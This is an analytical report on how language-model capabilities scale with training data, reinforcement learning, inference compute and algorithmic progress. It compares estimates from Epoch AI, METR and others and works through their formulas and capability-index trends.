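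This dispute is partly about the word "emergent". *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) asks whether an ability that improves smoothly on a finer measure should still count as emergent. A sudden rise on a pass-or-fail test is real for someone who needs a working program, because a program with one wrong line may not run. But it is weak evidence that progress has accelerated, since steady improvement can produce the same rise.

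### Running short of text

If model size and training data grow in equal proportion, the text a developer needs grows with the square root of compute. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that a model with ten trillion parameters would need 216 trillion tokens, about 150 times as many as Chinchilla was trained on. The best text runs out first, and Chinchilla's training already went through Wikipedia 3.4 times. The researchers warned that more data would probably help only if it was high-quality.

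The formula gives a rough idea of what a shortage of text would do. If a developer never had more than Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens, the data term would stay at 0.163 and the loss could never fall below 1.85, however large the model. More text would lower this floor.

Commercial incentives increase the demand for training text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, not counting the compute needed to run the model afterwards. A model needs about six operations per parameter for each training token and two for each token it writes. Once it has written three times as many tokens as it trained on, its answers have taken as much compute as its training. A smaller model trained on more text can therefore use less compute overall. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) extends the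 argument to models that generate many answers to each question. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, finds that the size of models relative to Chinchilla's recommendation has been falling by about half every 15 months.

Ord goes further in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* and says that pretraining growth stalled. That is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's estimate that training compute grows fivefold each year, unless much of the recent growth went into reinforcement learning.

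### Reinforcement learning from a small base

Reinforcement learning on checkable problems offers a way around the shortage of text. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent over 400,000 hours of GPU time measuring what it buys, mostly on mathematics problems. Their results follow an S-curve:

R = R₀ + (M − R₀) / (1 + (H/C)^s)

R is the share of new problems that the model solves after training with compute C, and R₀ is the share it solved at the start. M is the ceiling on R, H is the compute needed for half the possible gain, and s sets the steepness of the curve. If s is 1, a model achieves 9 per cent of its possible gain at a tenth of H, 50 per cent at H, 91 per cent at ten times H and 99 per cent at a hundred times H. A tenfold increase in compute can therefore raise R a great deal or hardly at all, depending on where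 it falls on the curve.

The researchers fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of one run and correctly predicted the result at 100,000. Such a prediction can help a developer decide whether to continue a run, but one doubling is weak evidence of what a thousandfold increase would do. Using more precise numbers in the network's last layer raised the curve's ceiling from 52 to 61 per cent, and a larger model had a higher ceiling too. Each curve applies to a fixed model and a fixed set of problems, so a plateau in one run doesn't mean that reinforcement learning in general has stopped working.

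Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, estimates that reinforcement learning gives poor returns on extra compute, using charts that OpenAI published with its o1 and o3 reasoning models. The charts show scores on AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition. A hundredfold increase in compute for reinforcement learning raised o1's score from about 33 to 66 per cent, while the same increase in compute at answer time raised it from about 20 to 80 per cent. At those rates, matching the second improvement would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. The o3 chart agrees fairly well, as 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning raised scores from about 26 to 88 per cent.

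Returns like these were still worthwhile at first, because developers had used so little compute for reinforcement learning. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, used only 3.75 per cent as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining, according to Khatri and colleagues. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* puts the figure below 1 per cent for Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra and below 0.01 per cent for Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning. The table follows Ord's reasoning, with pretraining compute set at 1.

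| Reinforcement learning | Total training compute | Increase in the total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | – |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.09-fold |
| 1 | 2 | 1.8-fold |
| 10 | 11 | 5.5-fold |
| 100 | 101 | 9.2-fold |

The first tenfold increase in reinforcement learning adds 9 per cent to total training compute, and the last multiplies the total by more than nine. A chart from xAI suggested that its Grok 4 had reached the middle row by July 2025. Ord estimated in November 2025 that reinforcement learning had grown about a millionfold while at most doubling the total cost of training, and that another millionfold increase would be unaffordable. His arithmetic is sound, and Epoch AI had made a similar prediction earlier in 2025. Once reinforcement learning uses much of the training compute, it can't keep growing tenfold every few months when the total grows about fourfold a year.

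Ord's estimate of the returns is weaker. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) notes that it depends on slopes read from a few data points, and that methods have probably improved since o1 and o3. The best method in Khatri and colleagues' experiments improved more than twice as steeply as a common older one, although at a much smaller scale. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, by Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, reports that scores on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, rose from about 10 to 25 per cent during 2025, largely without bigger training runs. This suggests to them that developers have more good techniques left to find.

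Developers could run short of training problems as well as text. Epoch AI warns that they may struggle to find or write enough varied, checkable problems. Training on one subject also doesn't reliably help with others. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained two models, Qwen and Gemma, on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one got better while the other got worse.

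Their experiments also offer evidence on whether this training creates new abilities or draws out those learned in pretraining. On many mathematics tests, the trained models were more likely to succeed on a single attempt, but solved fewer problems than the originals when each had 1,024 attempts. Their answers had become more consistent but less varied. On a planning puzzle called BoxNet, however, Qwen's success rate rose from 3.8 to 9.9 per cent on one attempt and from 34 to 51 per cent with 1,024. About 13 per cent of its solutions to a sample of questions used a strategy absent from the original model's 16 attempts at the same question. Those strategies may not be new, since 16 attempts can easily miss one that the original model uses rarely.

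### Thinking for longer

Unlike training, longer reasoning requires extra compute for every answer. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* reports that extended thinking made Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet produce 10 to 20 times as much output.

Britain's AI Security Institute found that on hacking tasks, each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. If a doubling adds 5 points, going from 40 to 60 per cent takes 16 times as many tokens, and from 40 to 80 per cent takes 256 times as many. Around 8 per cent of the tasks in one set needed at least 10 million tokens.

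In simulated attacks on computer networks, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59 per cent, and AISI saw no plateau in that range. Newer models also did more with the same budget. With 10 million tokens, GPT-4o from August 2024 completed 1.7 of the 32 steps in one attack on average, while Claude Opus 4.6 from February 2026 completed 9.8.

Ruiloba Portilla, by contrast, found plateaus in every period for which he had data. He compared many models on standard benchmarks, several of which consist of separate questions, whereas AISI gave its models long tasks with many chances to try again. Extra time probably helps more on AISI's tasks. It can't supply a fact that a model hasn't learned, but it lets the model try another way of hacking into a system after one fails.

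Longer reasoning can partly make up for less training. On a set of difficult science questions, Ruiloba Portilla found that models trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens to match models that had ten times the training compute and used 111,300 tokens. He calls this a 25-fold difference, but those two figures give a ratio of about 14. Longer reasoning has limits, though, and *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that larger models could solve larger versions of the same problems.

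Using more tokens doesn't always mean getting worse returns. The post *Distinguish between inference scaling and larger tasks use* argues that models often use more tokens because they are doing bigger jobs, just as a person needs more hours for a longer task. If a model's cost stays at the same fraction of a person's as tasks get larger, the price per unit of work isn't rising. Once a model first reaches a given level of performance, the cost of matching it also falls quickly, by very roughly five- to tenfold a year according to Epoch AI, though benchmarks may exaggerate the drop because small models trained to imitate larger ones do especially well on them.

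In line with these arguments, the forum post *METR Time Horizons* predicted in early 2026 that the rapid growth in time horizons would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of compute. The Epoch Capabilities Index has risen steadily since September 2024, with no sign of a slowdown yet. But the index measures the combined effect of everything developers do, so better methods could be making up for falling returns to compute.

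## How much of the progress comes from better algorithms?

Language models improve partly because developers find methods that need less compute. Algorithmic progress is the factor by which the compute needed for a given result falls over time. A developer's effective compute is the amount it would have needed to get the same result with the methods of some earlier date. It equals the developer's physical compute multiplied by the savings since then. Most estimates of the saving are between 1.5-fold and tenfold a year. Much of the saving seems to depend on growth in compute, so the two are hard to separate. The estimates usually include gains from better training data, so the word "algorithmic" is slightly misleading.

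### Turning better methods into saved compute

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, added time to the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues:

L = E + A/(N·m^t)^a + B/(D·n^t)^b

L is still the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. t is the number of years since a reference date, and m and n are the factors by which each parameter and each token becomes more useful every year. Suppose m is 1.4 and n is 2. After a year, a model with 1/1.4 of the parameters and half the tokens reaches the same loss. Training compute is proportional to N × D, so the newer model needs only 1/2.8 of the compute.

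Halving the compute required for a given level of performance every eight months is the same as cutting it 2.83-fold a year, because a year contains one and a half such periods and 2^1.5 is 2.83. If physical compute also grows fivefold a year, as Epoch AI estimates for frontier language models, effective compute grows 14-fold a year. After three years at these rates, physical compute has grown 125-fold, better methods have cut requirements 23-fold, and effective compute has grown about 2,800-fold. On a logarithmic scale, better methods account for 39 per cent of that growth.

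Ho and colleagues fitted their formula to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, using each model's loss on Wikipedia articles or the Penn Treebank, a standard text collection. They tried about 90 versions of the formula and judged them by how well they predicted models left out of the fit. In the preferred version, the compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months (95 per cent confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), which means it fell 2.7-fold a year (1.8 to 6.3). Other researchers found a similar halving time, nine months, for image classification. Ho and colleagues later published a conference version of the paper with a 90 per cent interval of about 2 to 22 months, or 64-fold to 1.5-fold a year.

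Extrapolating from 2014 to 2023, they concluded that better methods had the same effect as a 22,000-fold increase in compute. Physical compute grew about a millionfold over the same period, so it contributed more. No pair of models in their data shows even a 10,000-fold saving in compute, and they warn that recent methods might bring little benefit in very small models.

They also tested for acceleration by letting the rate of progress change once, in a year between 2016 and 2020. Progress was clearly faster after the start of 2017 than before it, but the difference was small for the other years they tried. They don't consider this strong evidence of a speed-up, although they could easily have missed a modest one with the data they had.

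### What saved the compute?

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to trace the 22,000-fold saving to particular inventions. They used ablation experiments, in which researchers remove or replace one component of a network and measure how much more compute it needs to reach the same loss. The components they tested included the rule each neuron applies to its total, the way the network keeps track of word order, and the optimiser, which turns errors into changes in the weights. Most of the changes cut compute by less than a factor of two. All the changes together, including the move to a new type of network, saved 7.9-fold in small models, although multiplying the separate savings would have predicted 21.7-fold. Adding published estimates for innovations they hadn't tested brought the total to only 76-fold.

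The new type of network was the transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017. The leading language models before it were mostly LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which process a text one token at a time and compress the earlier tokens into a fixed-size memory. A transformer keeps the earlier tokens available and calculates how much each one matters for the next prediction. During training it can also process all the tokens in a passage at once, which suits GPUs.

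Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. The transformer's advantage grew with scale, as it would if the two types followed power laws with different exponents.

Suppose the avoidable loss is proportional to C^−0.05 with an old method and C^−0.06 with a new one, where C is compute relative to the point at which they perform equally. The old method needs C^1.2 to match the new one at compute C, so the new method reduces the compute needed by a factor of C^0.2. Every 100,000-fold increase in compute multiplies this saving by ten. If compute grows fivefold a year, the saving grows by 38 per cent a year, even if nobody invents anything after the switch.

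Gundlach and colleagues estimate that, at 2023 compute levels, the move from LSTMs to early transformers cut the compute needed for the same performance 352-fold. A better balance between model size and data, which developers learned from Hoffmann and colleagues, cut it another 3.7-fold. Both reductions depend on scale. In the second case, this is because Kaplan and colleagues' advice to favour bigger models did little harm in small training runs and more in large ones. All the innovations whose effect didn't depend on scale together cut compute only 2.6-fold. The total reduction is about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year from 2012 to 2023, and the two scale-dependent changes account for 88 per cent of it on a logarithmic scale.

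This explains most of the 22,000-fold figure, but it relies on a long extrapolation. The LSTM experiments used less than 10^17 FLOP, and the estimate applies to models trained with over 100,000 times as much. Over that range, small changes in the fitted exponents change the estimate greatly. An earlier version of the paper put the total at 6,930-fold, about twice the revised figure.

Gundlach and colleagues also show how much estimates of algorithmic progress depend on the model used for comparison. Their example is the mixture-of-experts model, a transformer that contains many sub-networks and sends each token through only a few of them. It needs roughly half as much compute as an ordinary transformer at any scale. If developers train such models with more compute each year, the saving relative to an LSTM grows by about 63 per cent a year, while the saving relative to an ordinary transformer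 stays the same. Someone who measures progress against an LSTM could therefore report rapid algorithmic progress for years even if nobody invented a better algorithm.

### Better data, and models that learn from models

The ablation experiments did not test the effect of training data, which may matter more than network design. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) chose one published model design and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained small models on combinations of them. The 2019 collection contained web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The 2025 collection drew on a far larger part of the web and used a trained classifier to select the text most likely to improve a model. At 10^19 FLOP of training, better data reduced the compute needed to reach the same scores on ten fairly easy tests 12-fold over the six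 years, while better model designs reduced it 3.7-fold.

Together, the 2025 design and the 2025 data cut the compute needed about 15-fold from the 2019 pair, or 1.57-fold a year, which is less than the 44-fold product of their separate savings. Patel and Han also warn that careful selection probably helps small models most, because they have less room for useless text. A large model needs so much text that strict filtering would mean training it on the same pages many times. They add that model research has mattered most by making very large training runs possible, a benefit that compute savings in small runs don't measure.

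*Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach, 2026) studies a competition to train a small copy of GPT-2 to a fixed loss as quickly as possible on eight H100 chips. The data and the model's size stay the same, so only the methods can improve. Comparing the records with the original GPT-2, Gundlach finds that the compute needed fell about 1.6-fold a year from 2019 to 2026. Including better data raises this to about 2.2-fold, but he thinks much of the difference comes from how developers use data. OpenAI probably trained GPT-2 on the same text ten or more times, which wasted compute whatever the quality of the text. He suspects that, for a fixed amount of data, better quality reduced the compute needed only two- to fourfold over the whole period. Some of the competition's winning methods may not work in larger models.

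Developers can also train a small model on the output of a larger one, a method called distillation. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of the abilities of the language model BERT with 3 per cent of the training compute. That 3 per cent leaves out the compute used to train BERT itself, without which DistilBERT couldn't have existed. Distillation therefore helps developers catch up with existing models much more than it helps them build better ones.

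Post-training, everything developers do to a model after pretraining, has produced some of the largest savings in compute. According to Epoch AI, a single technique usually improves a model as much as 5 to 30 times the training compute would, and the first reasoning models gained about as much on some science and mathematics tests as they would have from a tenfold increase in pretraining, though each answer costs more. Nobody outside the companies can calculate a reliable yearly rate of improvement from post-training, because developers publish too little about the compute they use for it.

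### Why the newest estimates disagree

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared the scores of 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam. They separated the effect of training compute from those of release date and developer. Between the first part of the period and the last, methods shared across the industry reduced the compute needed to reach a given score 7.5-fold, or about 3.5-fold a year. The compute used to train the top-scoring model grew roughly 5,000-fold over the same time, and compute explains 80 to 90 per cent of performance at the frontier.

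Methods mattered much more for small models. Among the major developers, the compute needed to reach a modest score fell 50-fold. Efficiency also varied widely within each company. The better models got as much from their compute as others would have got from 40 times more. However, the frontier result may overstate the role of compute, because the calculation assumes that extra compute helps equally under every method. If a method works best at large scale, part of its benefit will be counted as a benefit of compute.

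Tracking the model that reaches each level of ability with the least training compute gives much higher figures. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from MIRI, a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, fits a line through those models for each level and takes a weighted average of the slopes. The median slope is lower, at 16-fold a year. A few models can distort such lines badly. As Epoch AI points out, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. If that fivefold saving were repeated every month, it would amount to 244-million-fold a year.

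| Estimate | What it measures | Saving per year |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Model design and data in small models, 2019–2025 | 1.6-fold |
| Gundlach | Methods for one small model with fixed data, 2019–2026 | 1.6-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Known innovations, extrapolated to large models, 2012–2023 | 2.1-fold |
| Ho and colleagues | Pretraining compute for a fixed loss, 2012–2023 | 2.7-fold |
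| Mertens and colleagues | Shared methods, judged by exam scores, 2022–2025 | about 3.5-fold |
| Epoch AI | Best guess for all training, including post-training | 10-fold |
| MIRI | Cheapest model at each level of ability | 16- to 60-fold |

Anson Ho, a lead author of the 2024 study, made the tenfold guess in early 2026, with an 80 per cent range of 2 to 50. Ho doubts that better network designs could explain such a rate. DeepSeek-V3 appeared almost six years after GPT-2, so tenfold gains each year would make it about a million times more efficient, yet the two have broadly similar designs. Better data and scale-dependent methods could explain the difference, though Ho isn't sure their effects are large enough.

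The estimates rise down the table mostly because they include more things. The lowest come from small models and leave out post-training, while the highest include distillation and results on tests that developers may have trained for. The rise from about threefold in 2024 to tenfold in 2026 is therefore not good evidence that algorithmic progress has accelerated. Progress may have accelerated, since post-training has added a new source of gains, but no study has applied one measure to both periods with enough data to tell.

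*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) combines four estimates of algorithmic progress into a rate of 2.5-fold a year, with a range of 1.5 to 7.5. Tadepalli gives half the weight to a figure for the cost of running models, because he wanted to estimate how many AI workers a fixed stock of chips could support. The lowest of the four, about 9 per cent a year, counts only the 2.6-fold saving that Gundlach and colleagues found to be independent of scale. That seems too low for anyone with a large computer. A developer with 2023's compute who switched from an LSTM to a transformer would still need hundreds of times less compute for the same result, and the saving would stop growing only after the switch.

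### The falling price of a fixed level of performance

Prices offer separate evidence because they reflect the cost of running a model as well as training it. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) calculated what it cost to run models on standard tests between April 2024 and late 2025. They counted the tokens each model used, since a reasoning model can have a low price per token and still cost a lot per answer. Among the models that offered the best value, the cost of reaching a given score fell five- to tenfold a year. On a test of graduate-level science, it fell 31-fold a year for the highest group of scores and only 1.7-fold for the lowest.

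Cheaper chips and competition between companies lower prices, as do better algorithms. To reduce the effect of competition, the researchers looked separately at open-weight models, which any company can download and host, so sellers can't charge much more than the hardware costs. They then removed the improvement in hardware, about 1.3-fold a year. On the science test, the remaining fall in price was 3.2-fold a year, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 6.8.

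Even that remainder isn't purely an algorithmic gain. Developers can make a model cheaper to run by training a smaller one for longer or by distilling a larger one. Tadepalli cites an estimate that the first method takes 10 to 100 times as much training compute to cut running costs tenfold. With either method, the price falls because the developer or someone else spent more on training. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a post revised in February 2026, attributes most of the saving in running costs to distillation. It warns against treating the price figure as confirmation of similar estimates for training, since they measure different things.

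The price of a given level of performance has fallen, but the best performance is still expensive. *The Price of Progress* found that the average cost of running its tests stayed level or rose, because newer models were larger and reasoned for longer. The price of matching last year's models could fall tenfold whether the best models were improving very slowly or very quickly.

### Could algorithms improve without more compute?

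Compute and algorithmic progress affect each other, but multiplying them treats them as separate. In *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, Whitfill (2025) points out that laboratories choose how much compute and data to use after seeing how good their methods are. A laboratory with excellent methods might scale up further because it expects a better return, or it might save money because it is already ahead. The method of Ho and colleagues would underestimate algorithmic progress in the first case, because it would give compute too much credit, and overestimate it in the second.

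Whitfill tested this with simulated data in which algorithms improved by 45 per cent a year. The estimated rate was 16.5 per cent when better methods were paired with larger datasets and 93 per cent when they were paired with smaller ones. There is some evidence for the second pattern. The exponent that sets how quickly more data lowers the loss was about 0.37 in controlled experiments but only 0.04 in the fit by Ho and colleagues. The rate of progress is calculated by dividing by that exponent, so it could be nine times too high. Applied to the whole estimate, this correction would shrink a 2.8-fold yearly improvement to about 12 per cent. Whitfill calls it a first pass and notes that the exponents could differ for many other reasons, though Ho concedes that the criticism might be devastating.

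*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a simple example to show why scale-dependence matters for forecasts. Let T be training compute and A the quality of the algorithms. In the usual model, ability is A × T, so better algorithms can increase it without limit. In the alternative, better algorithms help only while A is below T. If T is fixed at 100 in that model, raising A from 10 to 50 increases ability from 1,000 to 5,000, but ability cannot exceed 10,000 without more compute.

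Real progress probably falls between these two cases. The paper also suggests that developers may have found methods suited to large scale because they were scaling up and looking for such methods. If compute stopped growing, they would have more reason to look for improvements at a fixed size, but we can't tell from past data how many they would find. Better training data could be one such improvement, since selecting it doesn't obviously require a larger model.

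Finding new methods takes compute as well. Alex Paino, who helped pretrain OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas look good in small experiments and fail in large ones. Other ideas can fail in small experiments and work in large ones, so a laboratory that tests only small models might discard them. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) argues, however, that researchers may often discover scale-dependent methods in small experiments, even if the full benefit appears only in large ones.

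How much this limits progress depends on whether extra researchers can make up for a shortage of compute. Tadepalli reports two estimates from a 2025 study by Whitfill and Wu, who measured the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute. An elasticity above 1 means that one can largely replace the other, and zero means that a laboratory needs both in fixed proportions. They found an elasticity of 2.58 when they counted all research compute, and −0.10, which is indistinguishable from zero, when they counted only experiments close to the size of the largest models. If the first estimate is right, a laboratory that couldn't buy more chips could keep improving its algorithms by adding researchers, but if the second is right, those researchers would spend their time waiting for compute.

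## Have language models been improving at a rising rate?

The two best measures of language models' ability across several years, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and METR's time horizon, have both risen faster since 2024 than they did before. Such measures are needed because growth in the inputs (chips, budgets and algorithms) doesn't show whether the models themselves are improving faster. It is less clear whether the rate has gone up again since 2024, because the evidence comes from a few models released in 2026, and METR's tasks are too short to measure the best of them properly.

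### How the ECI compares old and new models

No single test can cover many years of progress. GPT-4 would fail almost every question on a test that challenges the models of 2026, and those models would get nearly full marks on the tests of 2023. The ECI links many tests through the models that took more than one of them. It relies on item response theory, which examiners use to compare pupils who sat different papers. Epoch AI gives the formula for a mathematics index that it built on the same principle:

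P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

P is the chance that a model answers a question correctly, θ (theta) is the model's ability, and b is the question's difficulty. The discrimination, a, sets how sharply the question separates stronger models from weaker ones. The ECI uses whole tests instead of single questions.

Suppose a question has a difficulty of 150 and a discrimination of 0.2. A model with an ability of 150 gets it right half the time, a model at 155 gets it right 73 per cent of the time, and a model at 160 gets it right 88 per cent of the time. If the discrimination were only 0.05, the model at 155 would get it right 56 per cent of the time, so results on the question would be weak evidence of which model was better.

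A computer program searches for the abilities, difficulties and discriminations that together best reproduce all the known results. The results determine only how far apart the models are, so Epoch AI sets the scale by convention, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

A straight line on this scale means that the odds of success on a given question, the number of successes per failure, multiply by the same factor every year. If the best model gets a question with a discrimination of 0.2 right 10 per cent of the time, a year of progress at 6 points a year would raise that to 27 per cent. At 14 points a year, it would rise to 65 per cent.

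### How METR fits a time horizon

METR uses almost the same curve, but it takes the difficulty of each task from people. It pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks as quickly as they can, then averages the times of those who succeed. Where it has no usable times, an expert estimates one. Each model attempts each task several times, and METR (2026) fits this curve to the results, written here in a slightly simpler form:

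P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs, and h is the model's time horizon. When t equals h, P is one half. The slope β (beta) sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With a horizon of 12 hours and a slope of 0.6, a model should succeed in 80 per cent of attempts at tasks of about 1.2 hours and 40 per cent at tasks of 24 hours. METR therefore also reports an 80 per cent horizon, which in this example is about 1.2 hours.

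A model with a two-hour horizon may consistently succeed at some two-hour tasks and consistently fail at others, rather than having an even chance at each. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which had an estimated horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at the time. On tasks of one and a half to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. These lengths refer to how long the tasks take people, and models usually finish much sooner.

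### Four measures and eight curves

In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*, Epoch AI looked for a speed-up in four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50 per cent horizon, a combination of mathematics tests ranging from school competitions to FrontierMath, and WeirdML, a test in which models write code for unusual machine-learning problems. The researchers fitted eight curves to each measure, with y as the score and t as time in years.

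| Curve | Formula | What happens to the yearly gain |
|---|---|---|
| One straight line | a + bt | It stays the same |
| Two separate lines | One for reasoning models, one for the rest | It changes once, and scores can also jump |
| A line that may bend | Straight, with at most one bend | It changes at most once |
| Logarithmic speed-up | a + t(b + c ln t) | It rises by less and less |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | It rises by the same amount each year |
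| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | It keeps rising, at a pace set by p |
| Exponential | a + b·e^(ct) | It rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | It becomes infinite on a finite date |

A flexible curve can fit old data closely and still predict badly, so the researchers judged each curve on data that hadn't been used to fit it. They fitted it to the early models, compared its predictions with the models of the next six months, then added one more model to the fit and repeated the test. They also checked whether dropping a single model, or a short stretch of time, would change which curve performed best.

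Companies have been releasing models more often, which can make progress look faster than it is. To guard against that, the researchers prepared the data in four ways. One used only models that set a record, another used the main numbered releases of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and two tracked the best score day by day. All four led to the same broad conclusions.

The ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index had all sped up. Across the three measures together, the two separate lines predicted best. Reasoning models brought a one-off jump in scores, then improved two to three times as fast as other models. But on each measure alone, several of the curves that keep getting steeper predicted about as well, so Epoch AI couldn't settle on a growth rate.

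WeirdML showed no speed-up, and a single straight line predicted its scores best. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. Developers haven't aimed their reinforcement learning at such conditions. The test also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a change in the rate of improvement could easily go undetected.

These results are good evidence that progress sped up in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers, but weaker evidence about when and why. The two lines describe what happened well, but nobody could have drawn the one for reasoning models in June 2024, when the ECI tests begin, because no developer had released such a model.

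### Working out the slope

In September 2026, Epoch AI updated the ECI part of this analysis. Its figures of 14 and 6 points a year are the slopes of lines fitted to the 13 reasoning models that set a record on release and to 10 record-setting models without reasoning, respectively. Readers can roughly reproduce them by choosing two models from Epoch AI's table and dividing the difference in their scores by the time between them. The first two rows below do this for each whole period, and the others use different pairs from the same data.

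| From | To | Points gained | Years | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (126.2, March 2023) | GPT-4.5 (137.6, February 2025) | 11.4 | 1.96 | 5.8 |
| o1-mini (136.6, September 2024) | Claude Fable 5 (162.5, June 2026) | 25.8 | 1.74 | 14.9 |
| GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus (126.5, February 2024) | 0.3 | 0.96 | 0.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4.5 | 11.1 | 1.00 | 11.2 |
| o1-mini | GPT-5 (150.0, August 2025) | 13.4 | 0.90 | 14.8 |
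| o1 (142.7, December 2024) | GPT-5 | 7.3 | 0.64 | 11.5 |
| GPT-5 | Claude Fable 5 | 12.5 | 0.84 | 14.9 |

The difference between the first two rows remains even under the assumptions least favourable to a speed-up. Each score has a 90 per cent interval, which for GPT-4 runs from 120.8 to 130.1. If each of the four scores were at the end of its interval that most favoured "no speed-up", models without reasoning would have gained 9.5 points a year and reasoning models 12.3.

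However, the third and fourth rows suggest that the speed-up began before reasoning models. Models without reasoning gained almost nothing in the year after GPT-4, then 11 points in the next year. That second gain is much closer to the pace of reasoning models than the average of 6 points a year is. An error in GPT-4's score may partly explain the flat year. If GPT-4's true score were at the bottom of its interval, the gain in that year would have been nearly 6 points.

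An earlier analysis by Epoch AI also found an earlier date, putting a 90 per cent speed-up in the ECI in April 2024, five months before o1-preview and o1-mini came out. Part of the difference comes from the method. If scores jump and then rise more steeply, a line that can only bend must bend before the jump to reach the later scores. Epoch AI's two lines of September 2026 are 4.7 points apart when the first reasoning models appear, and if you extend the steeper one backwards, they cross in February 2024.

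These examples show why a slope from two end points is weak evidence. It ignores every model in between, and replacing one end point can halve or double the slope. A line fitted to all the models is better, but with only ten or thirteen models it still depends heavily on the first and last.

Scores from different editions of the index are also hard to compare, because Epoch AI re-estimates every score when it adds tests or results. In the earlier edition, o3-pro had 148.8 and GPT-5.2, released six months later, had 152.0. In September 2026 they had 147.5 and 153.3. Neither model had changed, but the slope between them rose from 6.5 to 11.5 points a year.

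*The Epoch Brief*, Epoch AI's newsletter, gave Claude Fable 5.2 the highest score so far in November 2026. Its score of 174 was five points above GPT-6 Astra's previous record. Measured from Claude Fable 5 in June, scores rose by 27 points a year. But the June model's score of 162.5 comes from the September edition, and an error of two points over five months would change the slope by about 5 points a year. June is also a favourable starting point, because no newer model had beaten Claude Fable 5 by the beginning of September. Measured from o1-mini, the slope to Claude Fable 5.2 is 17 points a year.

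A fairer comparison uses the forecast from Epoch AI's September line, which was 168.0 for 12 November, with a 90 per cent range of 164.5 to 174.1. Claude Fable 5.2 is six points above the line, or about five months ahead of it, and almost at the top of the range. A score that high would be unusual but possible if the old trend had continued. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra is the other model at the top of the index (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*), which makes it less likely that Claude Fable 5.2's score is a fluke.

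### METR's revised doubling times

METR's figures have changed too, partly because METR changed its tasks. In January 2026, it enlarged its set from 170 to 228 tasks and raised the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. For models since 2023, the estimated doubling time of the 50 per cent horizon fell from 165 days to 131. The new tasks lowered the horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 per cent and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55 per cent, which made the climb between them steeper. METR thinks the new set is better but probably measures a slightly different trend.

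In March, METR corrected a mistake in its fitting program, which had included a penalty for steep curves. The penalty made every curve too shallow and inflated the horizons of the strongest models, and removing it reduced recent estimates by up to 20 per cent. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which uses METR's data file as it stood in October 2026, gives a corrected doubling time of 129 days since 2023, with a 95 per cent interval of 104 to 158. METR published its own figure of 89 days, for the period since 2024, before the correction.

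The 50 per cent horizons of the best models depend heavily on a few results. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at 12 hours. When METR's analyst altered the data so that the model succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, the estimate fell to 9 hours, even though the altered results were better. The occasional failures on very easy tasks had made the fitted curve shallower, so it fell to 50 per cent at a longer task length.

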